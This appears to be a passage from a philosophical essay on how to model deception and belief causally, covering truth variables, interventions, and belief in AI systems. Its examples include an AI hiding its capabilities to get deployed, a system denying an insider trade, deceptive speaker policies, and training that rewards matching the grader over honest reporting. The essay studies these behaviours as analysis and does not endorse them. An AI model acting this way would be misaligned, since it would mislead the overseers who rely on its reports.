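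The effect of making a report true likewise depends on how you do it. Suppose the reviewer has called a buggy program clean, and the user installs whatever the reviewer calls clean. If you correct the report, the user won't install the program, but if you fix the bug, the user will install a program that works. "Set T to 1" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, because T is derived from the report and the facts, and changing either one can make T equal 1 with different effects. Setting total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way, since it is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, note that a standard causal model can't contain all three quantities, and they extend causal models to allow constraints of this sort.

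### Which two variables to keep

Any two of X, M and T determine the third, so a modeller could keep any pair. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes studies this kind of choice in general and calls a change from one set of variables to an equivalent set a translation. Spirtes's example has two particles on a line, at positions P₁ and P₂. The sums C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂ contain the same information, since you can work out the positions from them. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so an action on one variable in the first description is an action on two in the second. Conversely, lowering C to 4 while leaving D at 8 requires moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4 at the same time.

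The three pairs differ in the same way. Suppose the program is clean and the reviewer has called it clean. The table lists three things that could have gone differently and which variables would change in each description.

| What is different | {X, M} | {X, T} | {M, T} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the report so that it reports a bug | M | T | M and T |
| Someone adds a bug after the review | X | X and T | T |
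| Someone adds a bug before the review, and the reviewer finds it | X and M | X | M |

Each pair has one row in which both variables change, so we can't find the best pair by counting changes. But in the {X, M} column, a process that someone could interrupt connects the two changes. If you hide the program from the reviewer, X changes but M need not. The other two columns have no such process. If someone edits the report but not the program, no further step can stop the truth of the report from changing.

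### Keeping the facts and the report

Most formal work on deception uses {X, M} and computes truth from it, as the checking program of Sahbane and colleagues does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also does this. The paper is about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. It defines truthfulness without a variable for truth. An answer is truthful if it equals the actual value of the variable that the question was about, and a policy is truthful if it has no chance of giving any other answer.

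### Letting the speaker choose whether to tell the truth

With the pair {X, T}, the speaker decides whether to tell the truth, which is a natural way to talk about liars. In the second game that Sahbane and colleagues use, the speaker sees a number X, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends a number to a listener, who bets on X. The speaker usually benefits when the bet is right, but one time in ten it does better if the listener bets one too high (counting 0 as one above 2). The deceptive policy is to report X + 1 on those occasions and X otherwise. A listener who follows the signal is still right nine times in ten, compared with one in three by guessing, so the listener does better to keep following it.

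You could describe this speaker as choosing an error K, which is 0 for an honest report and 1 for the profitable lie. X and K meet the requirement, since all nine combinations are possible. But K has three values and T has only two, so setting T to 0 doesn't determine what the speaker reports. If X is 1, for example, a false report could be 0 or 2, and only one of those earns the extra profit.

{X, T} also misrepresents what the speaker knows. Suppose the reviewer can't open the program and calls every program clean. Its report doesn't depend on X, so {X, M} correctly has no arrow from X to M. But the report is true exactly when the program is clean, so T depends on X. With T as the decision, the graph needs an arrow from X to T, which in a causal game implies that the reviewer can see the program. If the modeller leaves the arrow out, the model lets the reviewer choose to make a true report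 without seeing the program.

Translation can also create correlations without a causal explanation. Suppose the reviewer still cannot see the program and now reports at random, saying "clean" nine times out of ten. Its reports are true 90% of the time for clean programs and 10% of the time for buggy ones. X and T are strongly correlated, although no causal process connects the program to the reviewer. Likewise, in Spirtes's particle example, if the positions are independent and each has a variance of 1, then C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no hidden common cause.

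*Green and grue causal variables* extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, and explores how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help to choose between sets of variables. In the reviewer example, which variable gives the simpler equation depends on the reviewer's policy. If the reviewer always tells the truth, T = 1 is simpler than M = X. If it always says "clean", M = 0 is simpler than T = 1 − X. A modeller who wants to compare policies therefore can't use simplicity to choose the variables.

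The instruction given to the reviewer is a better variable for the choice to tell the truth than truth itself. Let I be 1 if someone instructs the reviewer to report correctly and 0 if someone instructs it to lie. The reviewer could ignore the instruction or misread the program, so all eight combinations of X, I and M are possible. Using I keeps what was useful about {X, T} and allows the reviewer to tell the truth by accident.

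### Changing the words and changing the world

The pair {M, T} is the worst choice. If T is held at 1 and M changes from 0 to 1, X must also change from 0 to 1 to keep the report true. The model therefore implies that the reviewer puts a bug in the program by reporting one, but editing the report leaves the program unchanged. Yet all four combinations of M and T are possible, so the pair satisfies independent manipulability. That requirement is therefore not sufficient for a good causal model, though it is necessary.

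Using M and T as a pair still causes a problem if the modeller treats the program as an exogenous variable and draws an arrow from M to T. The equation would correctly predict how T changes when someone edits the report, but an intervention on T leaves the exogenous variables as they are. If the program has a bug and the reviewer has reported it, setting T to 0 gives a combination of values that the table of eight rules out.

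When the experimenter edits the report and T changes, a more stubborn defence is to reply that the edit was an intervention on both M and T. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this move with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again. He keeps trying until he gets the result she predicted, and she takes this as confirmation.

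Under Sofia's rule, no result could count against her. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we decide what counts as an intervention in this way, every causal model that fits the observed data is automatically correct about interventions too. Their proof covers causal Bayesian networks, the probabilistic relatives of structural equations. They also prove that any interpretation that satisfies four intuitive conditions is circular in this way. Interpretations that let experiments refute a model may have to violate one of those conditions.

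So we need to decide which actions count as interventions on a single variable before we see their effects. Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting with a set of elementary actions and defining the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism for only one variable. If the elementary actions are editing the program and editing the report, the variables should be X and M. This illustrates Woodward's point that researchers who choose different variables will reach different causal conclusions.

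One reason to choose those actions is that the program and the report are in different places, like the two particles, so someone can change either without changing the other. Spirtes doesn't think that separation in space can settle the choice of variables in general, because psychological and social variables often concern the same region, as GDP and inflation do. It works well enough for reports about programs or the weather, but it helps much less when speakers talk about their own minds.

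### Strings and assertions

So far, M has stood for what the reviewer asserts, but a modeller might instead want a variable for the words it produces. The same words can express different assertions. If the reviewer can only answer "yes" or "no", "yes" reports a bug when the question was "Does it have a bug?" and denies one when the question was "Is it clean?" Let S be the string and Q the question. S and Q together fix M, just as M and X fix T. So S, Q and M are another triple in which every pair passes, and a modeller who includes S and Q has to leave out M.

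Whether T seems separately settable also depends on whether the model uses strings or assertions. If the model includes the program, the string and the truth of the answer but omits the question, all eight combinations are possible. For example, the program can have a bug and the reviewer can falsely answer "yes" if the question was "Is it clean?" Truth then seems to be a third variable.

However, changing T while keeping the program and the string fixed requires changing the question or the language. (The label "Gift" on a bottle means "poison" in German.) Changing the question would normally change the reviewer's answer too, because the reviewer responds to it. T passes here only because it stands in for a variable that the modeller left out. If the question is added back to the model, only eight of the sixteen combinations of values are possible.

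Friedl and colleagues avoid much of this by including the question in their model. The question variable takes the names of the other variables as its values, and the answer variable takes their possible values. In their main example, an AI system receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The answer "20" may be true if the question was about temperature and false if it was about wind speed. The answer alone is more like a string, which makes an assertion when combined with the question.

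This assumes that a question refers unambiguously to one variable, in a language that the developers and the AI system share, an assumption that Friedl and colleagues list among the limitations of their work. If they don't share a language, one string can express two assertions, one by the speaker's conventions and one by the listener's, and the first might be true while the second is false. A modeller then has to specify which assertion T is about.

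### Is a reward for correct answers a truth variable?

Utility variables raise the same problem. Friedl and colleagues give an agent a utility of 1 if it correctly states the measurement it was asked about, and 0 otherwise. If U means "the answer was correct", then U is the truth variable, and nobody can set it separately from the answer and the facts. But U could also be a physical event, such as a training program writing 1 in a log. A software fault could write 1 after a wrong answer, so U would meet the requirement.

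Parts of the 2026 paper make more sense on the second reading. Its formal definition of an intervention allows changes to the distribution of any set of variables, including utilities. The training data also include a recorded value of U for each sample, and someone could tamper with that record but not with whether the answer was correct.

Friedl and colleagues also model the grader, with a variable E for the answer the grader thinks is right. U is then 1 if the agent's answer matches E. One of their examples is an AI system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, rewarding true answers is the same as rewarding answers the engineer agrees with. The two differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that can't distinguish between equally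 capable agents may therefore produce one that predicts what the grader thinks instead of reporting what it believes itself.

In this example, X and E match throughout training, but they are separately settable because the engineer could have made a mistake. T and the pair {X, M} also match throughout training, but no code could separate them. So a modeller who wants a variable in place of truth could use the grader's verdict on the report, which is separately settable only because graders can be wrong.

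The war game has this problem too. The speaker's type and the two decisions have eight possible combinations. The speaker's utility can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the listener's can be 0 or 1, so the five variables together have 8 × 4 × 2 = 64. If the utilities only record how much each agent likes an outcome, only eight of these are possible, so the standard example of deception in a causal game breaks the requirement. This does little harm, because nothing in the war game depends on a utility variable, and the modeller can replace both with formulas for scoring outcomes. But in a model of training, rewards change what the agent later does, so U has effects and has to be an event.

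### When speakers talk about themselves

The reviewer is separate from the program it describes. When a speaker makes a claim about itself, the fact X and the utterance M both belong to the same agent, so it is less obvious that they can be set separately. It often helps to use a separate variable for each point in time.

| Claim | What makes it true | Do separate times make X and M separately settable? |
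|---|---|---|
| "I did not make that trade" | An earlier act | Yes |
| "I will retreat" | A later act | Yes |
| "The bank will fail", if the forecast starts a run on the bank | A later event that the forecast causes | Yes |
| "I believe it" | The speaker's belief | Only if the belief can differ from the words |
| "I am replying in English" | The reply itself | No |

Separate times never make T separately settable. At most, they ensure that the fact and the utterance are two variables.

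A claim about an earlier act is the easiest case. Shkolnikov considers a system that may have traded on insider information and is then asked about it. Whether or not it traded, the system may lean towards saying that it did or that it didn't. Denying a real trade protects the system's gains, whereas confessing to one that never happened brings no advantage. This comparison requires all four cases, which are possible because the trade and the report are separate events. A modeller who used one variable for the system's conduct, with the values "trades" and "denies trading", could not represent a system that does both.

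Sometimes the earlier act that a speaker reports never took place. In another of Shkolnikov's examples, a user tells a language model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. A language model computes scores for possible next words, and a separate step picks one, sometimes at random. Suppose this step is random only for the final answer. The model is then in the same state in every run before the user asks, yet it may give a different number each time. So the model made no earlier choice specific to the run in which it answered 7. A variable for the number chosen at the start needs an extra value for "none", and when it has that value, "I chose 7" is false.

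Claims about later acts can produce contradictions. Suppose a speaker in the war game announces whether it will retreat. Let M be its announcement and A its act, each equal to 1 for retreat and 0 otherwise. The speaker always announces what it will do, so M = A. But it also likes to surprise the listener by doing the opposite of what it announced, so A = 1 − M. Together these equations imply A = 1 − A, which has no solution when A is 0 or 1.

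The careless camper example leads to the same equations if a single variable F records whether there is a fire at any time. Halpern and Hitchcock then get C = 1 − F and F = C, where C stands for camping, and these equations have no solution. They remove the loop by using separate variables for fires in May and June, F₁ and F₂, which gives C = 1 − F₁ and F₂ = C × (1 − F₁).

The contrary speaker needs the same treatment. Let P₀ be its plan before it speaks, M₁ its announcement and A₂ what it then does. The speaker announces its plan, not its later act, so the equations are M₁ = P₀ and A₂ = 1 − M₁. If it plans to retreat, it announces a retreat and then defends. The announcement is false, but there is no contradiction.

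It is still unclear which time T, the truth of the announcement, should belong to. If T belongs to the moment of speaking, stopping the speaker from retreating later would change something in the past, as if a fire in June had sent the camper on his earlier trip. If T belongs to the moment of acting, it is just a comparison of the act with a record of the announcement. In Spirtes's models, causes always come before their effects, so a function of variables at a single time only redescribes them. T remains a derived variable either way.

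Even when a forecast makes itself true, the forecast and the outcome are separately settable, so no combination of X and M is ruled out. Suppose that depositors believe whatever a prominent forecaster says about a bank. If the forecaster predicts failure, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the forecaster predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. So X₂ = M₁, and the forecast comes true either way. But this relation is causal, because a central bank could break it by lending the bank enough money to survive the run.

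The pair {M, T} gives the right answer for the bank, although it failed for the program. If T stays at 1 and the forecast switches from survival to failure, the bank's fate switches too, as it really would. All four combinations of M and T are possible in both cases, so we can't use independent manipulability to tell which case the pair gets right. For that, we have to know whether the words affect the facts.

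Giving each time its own variable also helps to identify what a listener is deceived about. Suppose the forecaster knows the bank is sound and predicts its failure to start a run. The depositors come to believe that the bank will fail, and it does. Their belief is true, so by the three-clause definition the forecaster hasn't deceived them about the bank's future. But they may also have come to believe that the bank was already unsound on the day of the forecast. That belief was false, and the forecaster did not share it. A model with only one variable for the state of the bank can't represent both beliefs.

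Assigning times to the variables helps less when the reviewer says "I believe the program has a bug", because the truth of that claim depends on the reviewer's belief and not on the program. If the reviewer is sincere but mistaken, "the program has a bug" is false, but "I believe the program has a bug" is true. Friedl and colleagues likewise define honesty by comparing an answer with the agent's own model of the world. The modeller can date the belief and the words separately if the belief exists before the reviewer speaks and could be the same whatever it goes on to say. If the belief is instead defined from the reviewer's policy for speaking, there is no earlier event to date.

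Even {X, M} fails for "I am replying in English". Anyone who produces that sentence is replying in English, so the fact can't change while the words stay the same. The fact and the utterance are a single event and need only one variable.

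## Can a speaker's belief be a separate variable from its words and from the facts?

When a reviewer reports "I believe the program has a bug", the report can be insincere only if the belief is distinct from the report. Philosophers disagree about what belief is. Friedl and colleagues summarise two of the main views. Dispositionalist theories define belief by its correspondence to behaviour, and representationalist theories define it by an internal mental representation. AI deception researchers have used both, and some have instead given the agent its own causal model. Some of these approaches do not allow belief to be a separate variable.

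### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

To apply the behavioural definition of belief to a proposition φ, we need to know three things: what the agent does (D), what it would do on observing that φ is true (d₁), and what it would do on observing that φ is false (d₀). Let B be 1 if the agent believes φ. Then

$$B = 1 \iff D = d_1 \text{ and } d_1 \neq d_0$$

B depends on nothing else about the agent, so it is a derived variable, like truth. We determine B by comparing an act with other acts the agent would have performed, rather than an utterance with the facts.

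This table covers the four deterministic policies of the war-game speaker when it is weak.

| Speaker's policy | What it does | What it would do if strong | Believes it is weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | Defend | Defend | No |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | Retreat | Defend | Yes |
| Always retreat | Retreat | Retreat | No |
| Retreat if strong, defend if weak | Defend | Retreat | Yes |

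The weak speaker believes it is weak exactly when the two acts differ. The pattern is the same as for reports, which were true exactly when they matched the program, except that this belief requires a mismatch. Any two of the last three columns can take all four combinations of values, but the three together can take only four of the eight.

Intervening on this belief is also ambiguous. The speaker in the bottom row defends and believes that it is weak. An experimenter could remove the belief by making the speaker also defend when it is strong, which changes nothing in this game, or by making it retreat now, in which case the listener attacks.

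Models of deception usually have no variable for what an agent would have done, because that is part of its policy. The table contains all four combinations of belief and act, but this doesn't show that the two can be set separately. The rows describe speakers with different policies, and in any particular game the agents' payoffs limit which policies make sense. The listener gains by attacking weak speakers and sparing strong ones, so it holds off exactly when it believes the speaker is strong. A listener that held off while believing the speaker was weak would have to spare the weak and attack the strong. To change the listener's belief without changing its act, an experimenter would have to change what the listener wants.

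### Beliefs about what the speaker can see

The table has no column for the belief that the speaker is strong, because every entry would be "No". More generally, an agent that observes whether φ is true can't have a false belief about φ on the behavioural definition. If φ is false, the agent has observed this, so it acts as it does on observing that φ is false. To believe φ, it would have to act differently, which is a contradiction.

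This failure is worse than the one for truth because it already arises with two variables, type and belief. A strong speaker can believe that it is strong (if it is honest) or not believe it (if it always defends), but a weak speaker cannot believe that it is strong. One of the four combinations of type and belief is therefore impossible.

If the speaker observes whether φ is true, part of the definition of deception also becomes redundant. The third clause, that the speaker does not believe φ, follows from the requirement in the second that φ is false. The speaker observes X in both of the games that Sahbane and colleagues used, so their checking program would have given the same results without checking the speaker's belief.

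The worked example says that the speaker "does not believe that X = weak", but the third clause is about φ, the proposition that the speaker is strong. The slip is easy to miss because a speaker that always defends believes neither proposition, so the verdict is the same. In the second game, the verdict would change. Suppose the number is 0 and the speaker reports 1 because, on this occasion, it profits if the listener bets 1. It would have reported 2 if the number had been 1, and 0 if the number had been 2, so by the behavioural test it believes that the number is 0. It doesn't believe φ (that the number is 1), and it is deceiving the listener. Testing whether it fails to believe the truth would wrongly classify it as not deceiving. The program tests φ, so the mistake is only in the prose.

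We could strengthen the third clause to require that the speaker believe φ to be false. The liar in the number game would still count as deceiving. The speaker that always defends would not, because it has no behavioural belief about its strength, so the standard example of deception in a causal game would no longer count as deception. Sahbane and colleagues start from a philosophical definition that requires only that a deceiver not believe the falsehood, so a speaker with no opinion can deceive. That seems right for a reviewer who can't open the program and calls it clean to please the user. But it is odd to say that the weak speaker has no opinion, since it can see that it is weak. We would normally say that it knows this, but under the definition the knowledge counts only if it affects what the speaker does.

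We can make false beliefs possible by having the speaker learn the fact through a measurement that can be wrong. Suppose the speaker can't see its own strength and relies on a scout, whose report is right 19 times out of 20. A weak speaker that follows a mistaken report will defend, but it would have retreated if it had observed its weakness, so it falsely believes that it is strong. Type and belief can now occur in all four combinations, and the third clause makes a difference because it excuses a speaker that the scout has misled.

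But the clause excuses only speakers that act on the report. A speaker that always defends has no belief about its strength, even if the scout has misled it. The clause about intention excuses this speaker instead. Following the report would also have led it to defend, so in that setting avoiding an attack was not its reason for preferring its own policy.

### "It said so because it believed so"

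We often explain what a speaker says by what it believes, as when we say that the reviewer called the program clean because it believed the program was clean. If this is a causal claim, the belief and the report must be separate variables. A similar problem arises for functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role. On a simple functionalist account, pain is the state that tissue damage causes and that causes avoidance behaviour. Rellihan (2024) argues in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* that states of this kind can't meet Woodward's requirement of independent fixability.

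Functionalism defines pain as the state that causes avoidance behaviour. Let P be 1 if you are in pain and A be 1 if you show avoidance. If the two variables can be set separately, P = 1 and A = 0 must be possible together. But nothing counts as pain under the definition unless it causes avoidance, so the combination is a contradiction. It follows that pain can't be a cause of avoidance, which conflicts with the definition. Rellihan treats this as a reductio ad absurdum of the idea that mental states are functional states, though the paper's conclusion leaves open whether to give up functionalism or Woodward's theory of causation.

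The nerve activity that plays the role of pain doesn't have this problem. The stock example in philosophy is the firing of C-fibres. A surgeon could cut the connection between your C-fibres and the neurons that start the avoidance, and the C-fibres would then fire without any avoidance. So C-fibre firing can cause avoidance. But C-fibres firing in a petri dish would not amount to pain, so the firing isn't pain on its own. For a functionalist, pain requires C-fibre firing in surroundings where it has its usual causes and effects.

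Rellihan considers two repairs. One is to define pain as a state that would lead to avoidance if the surroundings stayed the same, so that pain can occur without avoidance. But a creature would then count as being in pain even if its C-fibre firing always changed the surroundings in time to prevent avoidance, which no functionalist would accept. The other is to say that pain causes avoidance with some probability *p*. Pain can then occur without avoidance, but the effect in the definition is now the probability of avoidance, and pain without that probability is still impossible.

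The behavioural definition of belief is even easier to object to, because it doesn't mention an inner state. In the war game, the listener's belief that the speaker is strong consists partly of holding off. So saying that the listener held off because of that belief is a bit like saying that a pill makes people sleep because it has sleep-inducing power. Rellihan notes that the philosopher Ned Block raised a similar objection to functionalism.

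Rellihan's paper has another argument that carries over well to belief. Suppose that either tissue damage or existential angst can cause pain, and that this time the cause is tissue damage. If someone removes the unused connection between angst and C-fibres, the C-fibre firing no longer has the full role that defines pain, but you still pull your hand away. So part of what defines the state as pain has no effect on what you do. Now suppose someone tampers with the listener so that it would no longer attack a speaker it had seen to be weak. When the speaker defends, the listener still holds off. But it would now hold off whatever it observed, so by the behavioural definition it no longer believes that the speaker is strong.

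The simplest reply is that beliefs produce acts only in combination with goals. If you believe it is raining, you will take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry, so the belief can occur without the act, and the two can be set separately. But if the definition also settles what someone with that belief and those goals will do, then beliefs, goals and acts cannot all be set separately. The same problem arises for the weak speaker's belief, its act and what it would do if strong.

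A more promising reply is to identify the belief with the particular inner state that plays the belief's role. Philosophers call this realizer functionalism. Rellihan's argument is only against role functionalism, the view that being in pain means having some state or other that plays the role of pain. An inner state can be set separately from behaviour, as C-fibre firing can. One drawback is that a human and an AI system with very different insides would not share a belief in the sense of being in the same state. Researchers would also have to find the state.

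We could also judge what the reviewer believes by whether it installs the program on its own machine. It could then call a program clean and refuse to install it, so the belief and the report can be set separately. But installing the program doesn't cause the report. If anything explains both, it is something inside the reviewer, so this reply also leads back to an inner state.

Finally, "because it believed so" might be shorthand for a claim about what the act responds to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. One test is to see whether the dog still whines when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, that suggests a learned habit. The test involves two variables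 that can be set separately, the owner's scepticism and the dog's whining. It doesn't need a variable for the dog's belief. We can likewise ask whether the reviewer would have reported a bug if the program had contained one.

I think this last reply is enough for many practical purposes, but it gives up the idea that the belief itself caused anything. Some philosophers would rather defend mental causation within Woodward's framework. For example, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, propose an answer to the causal exclusion argument.

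### Giving the agent a model of its own

Friedl and colleagues use two causal models. One, written M*, records how the environment really works, and the other, Mᴬ, records how the agent takes it to work. Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable Y when the agent has observed *o*. The answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid o)$$

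An honest answer is the agent's best guess according to its own model. That guess doesn't depend on what the agent then says, so an agent can have one best guess and report another.

Their example is a football referee who uses linesmen's reports to decide whether a player is offside. If linesmen who are right 99% of the time wrongly report that a player is offside, a referee who trusts them and gives offside is honest but mistaken. A second referee has linesmen who are always right, but thinks someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal is onside, the referee disregards them and rules it offside. This referee is also honest, because the ruling matches what the referee believes. A corrupt referee could hold either belief and announce the opposite. The player's position, the referee's best guess and the ruling can therefore take all eight combinations.

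This approach also describes the war game better. The weak speaker sees its type, so its own model assigns probability 1 to its being weak, even if it always defends. The third clause of the definition of deception then holds because the speaker knows φ is false, not because it acts the same way whether or not φ is true.

An agent's best guess isn't quite a belief. If the agent gives probability 0.4 to sun, 0.3 to rain and 0.3 to fog, the honest answer is "sun", although the agent thinks it is probably not sunny. Friedl and colleagues choose to interpret a question as asking for the agent's best guess rather than, for example, its probability. To use the third clause with a subjective model, a modeller would also have to decide how probable the speaker must think φ is to count as believing it.

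### The wind gauge

Friedl and colleagues assume that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes. If an observed variable has the value *o*, the agent believes that it does. They make this assumption to ensure that the agent's probabilities are always well defined. The behavioural definition implies something similar but weaker, because it allows an agent to have no belief about what it saw. Under their assumption, an agent's belief about an observed fact with two values must match the fact, so only two of the four combinations of belief and fact are possible.

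As with the scout, a measurement that comes between the fact and the belief weakens their connection. In their weather example, the wind gauge at the reporting station is jammed and always shows "no wind". The AI system observes the reading but not the wind, which is a separate variable. Suppose it is usually windy at the station and the other measurements reveal nothing about wind. The system's best guess about the wind then depends on whether it knows about the jam.

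| Is it windy? | Gauge reading | Does the system know about the jam? | Its best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No wind | No | No wind (false) |
| Yes | No wind | Yes | Wind (true) |
| No | No wind | No | No wind (true) |
| No | No wind | Yes | Wind (false) |

Wind and belief about wind now take all four combinations, while the gauge reading stays the same. In the first row, an honest system gives a false answer. In the last row, the system knows more about the gauge but is still wrong because it relies on what is usually true.

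The stipulation still applies to the reading. If someone asks the system what the gauge shows, it can't be honestly mistaken. You could add another variable between the gauge and the system, such as the message the station transmits, but then the system can't be mistaken about the message. The agent will always observe some last variable, and its belief about that variable will always be correct.

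Where to put the observed variable is a modelling choice. It matters for language models, which can overlook a sentence in a long document. If we count the whole document as observed, the causal model rules out a language model that misses the sentence and sincerely denies that it is there. We could instead count the document as a fact that the system does not observe directly, and treat whatever it registers from the document as the observation. This allows for honest misreading, but it puts the observed variable inside the system.

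A system observes the instructions in its prompt, so they can affect its best guess as well as its willingness to report that guess. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that a prompt intended to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. The model might then be honest even when it contradicts what it said in another context.

### When a capable agent can't be wrong

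Belief and fact also become linked when an agent is capable enough. Friedl and colleagues consider environments where the agent's decision affects only its own payoff and the best policy depends on what the environment is like. They prove that in almost all such environments, if the agent's observations leave only one possible value for Y in the true model, then above some level of capability the agent's best guess about Y is always right.

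The proof starts from a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that the smaller an agent's regret, the closer the probabilities in its model must be to the true ones. Regret is the expected utility the agent loses by not following the best policy. Given the observations, the true value of Y has probability 1, so once the error in the agent's probabilities falls below one half, the true value must be its best guess.

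For such an agent, a false best guess is mathematically impossible. Y and the best guess can still be separate variables in a model where the agent could have been less capable. But if you add variables for whether the agent clears the threshold and whether its observations settle Y, the best guess cannot be false when both hold. As with truth, adding a variable can make an acceptable set of variables unacceptable.

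### When the players disagree about the game

Foxabbott and colleagues extend subjective models to games in which each player may be wrong about the game and about what the others think. A player's belief is a probability distribution over possible situations, each made up of a game and every player's beliefs in it. In one of their examples, an AI system mistakes an honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities in which the human sees only the AI's report.

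The AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. But the system thinks that the human gets 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a capable one. It therefore always reports low capabilities and expects the human to deploy it every time, which would give it an average of 1. In fact the human can see its capabilities and doesn't deploy it when they are high, because its report is then false. Its average is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

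If we correct the system's belief and leave the real game alone, the system does best to report truthfully and the human always deploys it. The system's average rises to 1, and the human's rises from 0.9 to 1. "It hid its capabilities because it thought this was a test for dangerous capabilities" is then an ordinary causal claim, because we can change the belief, hold the game fixed and see whether the report changes. We couldn't do this with the behavioural definition, where we worked out beliefs from acts, but here the modeller specifies the beliefs first and works out the acts from them.

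A system with low capabilities will report that they are low, whichever test it thinks it is taking. Its report therefore doesn't reveal which test it thinks it is taking, but the causal model still includes that belief as a variable.

To predict what the players will do, Foxabbott and colleagues suppose that people and AI systems think about each other's beliefs only to some finite depth. At the deepest level, a player treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed and chooses its best response. The modeller replaces the player's beliefs with this policy, moves up a level and repeats. In the example, the system works out that the human will deploy it if it reports low capabilities, so it always reports low capabilities. The human anticipates this, checks the system's real capabilities and deploys it only if the report is true. Beliefs determine policies at each step (apart from ties), but this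 is a prediction about rational players and not a definition of belief, because a player could make a mistake and choose something else.

Some beliefs still can't be set separately in these games. Each player is certain of its own beliefs, so the variables for "the system thinks this is a capability test" and "the system thinks that it thinks so" must always have the same value. This rules out self-deception, so a speaker who says "I believe the program has a bug" can lie about the belief but can't be honestly mistaken about having it.

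Game theorists usually go further and assume that all players start from the same probability distribution and update it on their own information. In the AI example, that distribution would have to give probability zero to the real situation, because the system is certain that it is in a different one. Foxabbott and colleagues drop the assumption to allow cases like this.

### Belief as an internal state

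We still need an account of what makes a particular subjective model the one that a real AI system has. If we infer the model only from the system's behavior across many environments, it is a summary of the system's policies. It then can't change unless the policies do, and belief is again a derived variable. For belief to be a separate variable, the subjective model has to describe something inside the system.

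*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that behaviour is a poor guide to what language models believe, and proposes looking for an internal representation of truth. For example, economists elicit people's beliefs by offering them bets, but it is unclear whether a language model would care about the money. A language model converts the words it reads into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Some pattern in the activations might mark a sentence as true or false, and the model might use this pattern when choosing what to write. Language models now do much more than they did in 2024, so their behaviour provides more evidence. But researchers can still see and edit every activation, which they can't do with people.

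Herrmann and Levinstein give four standards that a representation should meet to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, so that a model that strongly believes Paris is in France also disbelieves that Paris is not in France. Rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result.
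- **Uniformity:** it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model tends to rely on it in deciding what to write.

They illustrate use with a made-up case. A user wants to stay dry and can bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and recommends the umbrella. If a researcher edits the representation towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief.

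Let R be 1 if the reviewer's internal representation marks "the program has a bug" as true. For R to be set separately from the program (X) and the report (M), all eight combinations of their values must be possible, so R must be able to be wrong about the program. Harding, a philosopher whose criteria Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, requires that a representation be capable of misrepresenting. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this requirement redundant, because anything that represents truth could mark a claim wrongly. But a causal model needs it, because X and R can't be set separately if R is always right about the program. An internal representation can also be wrong about the prompt, so the same treatment covers a model that overlooks a sentence in a document.

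R must also not determine the report. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a system that aims to deceive and one that aims to tell the truth, although the two will behave quite differently. So a system can use a representation without saying what it represents. Timing also helps separate R from the report. Information in a standard language model flows only from earlier words to later ones and from earlier layers to later ones. If R forms while the reviewer is reading the question, it exists before the reviewer writes the first word of its answer, so "I believe the program has a bug" can be a claim about something that has already happened.

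The standard of use makes a representation's effects part of what it is to be a belief, so Rellihan's argument may apply here too. Whether it does depends on what R stands for. If R = 1 means "the reviewer has a representation of a bug that influences its reports", then R can't be 1 once someone has cut every route from the representation to the reports. If R stands only for the state of the activations, it can take either value whatever happens afterwards. We can then treat use as a fact about the arrow from R to M, and that fact gives us a reason to call R a belief. This is the realizer functionalist's solution, with activations in place of C-fibres.

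The standards still restrict models that contain several beliefs. Consider three variables for whether a system believes that Paris is in France, that Proust was French, and that both are true. If beliefs had to be perfectly coherent, only four of the eight combinations would be possible, as with Betty, Edward and whether they agree. Herrmann and Levinstein require only approximate coherence, so the system can sometimes be inconsistent. But if someone edited it to be inconsistent most of the time, its representations would no longer count as beliefs. The same would happen if nearly all of its obvious beliefs were false, though any one of them can be. It is safer to choose beliefs in logically unrelated propositions, or to let the variables stand for activations, which don't have to be coherent.

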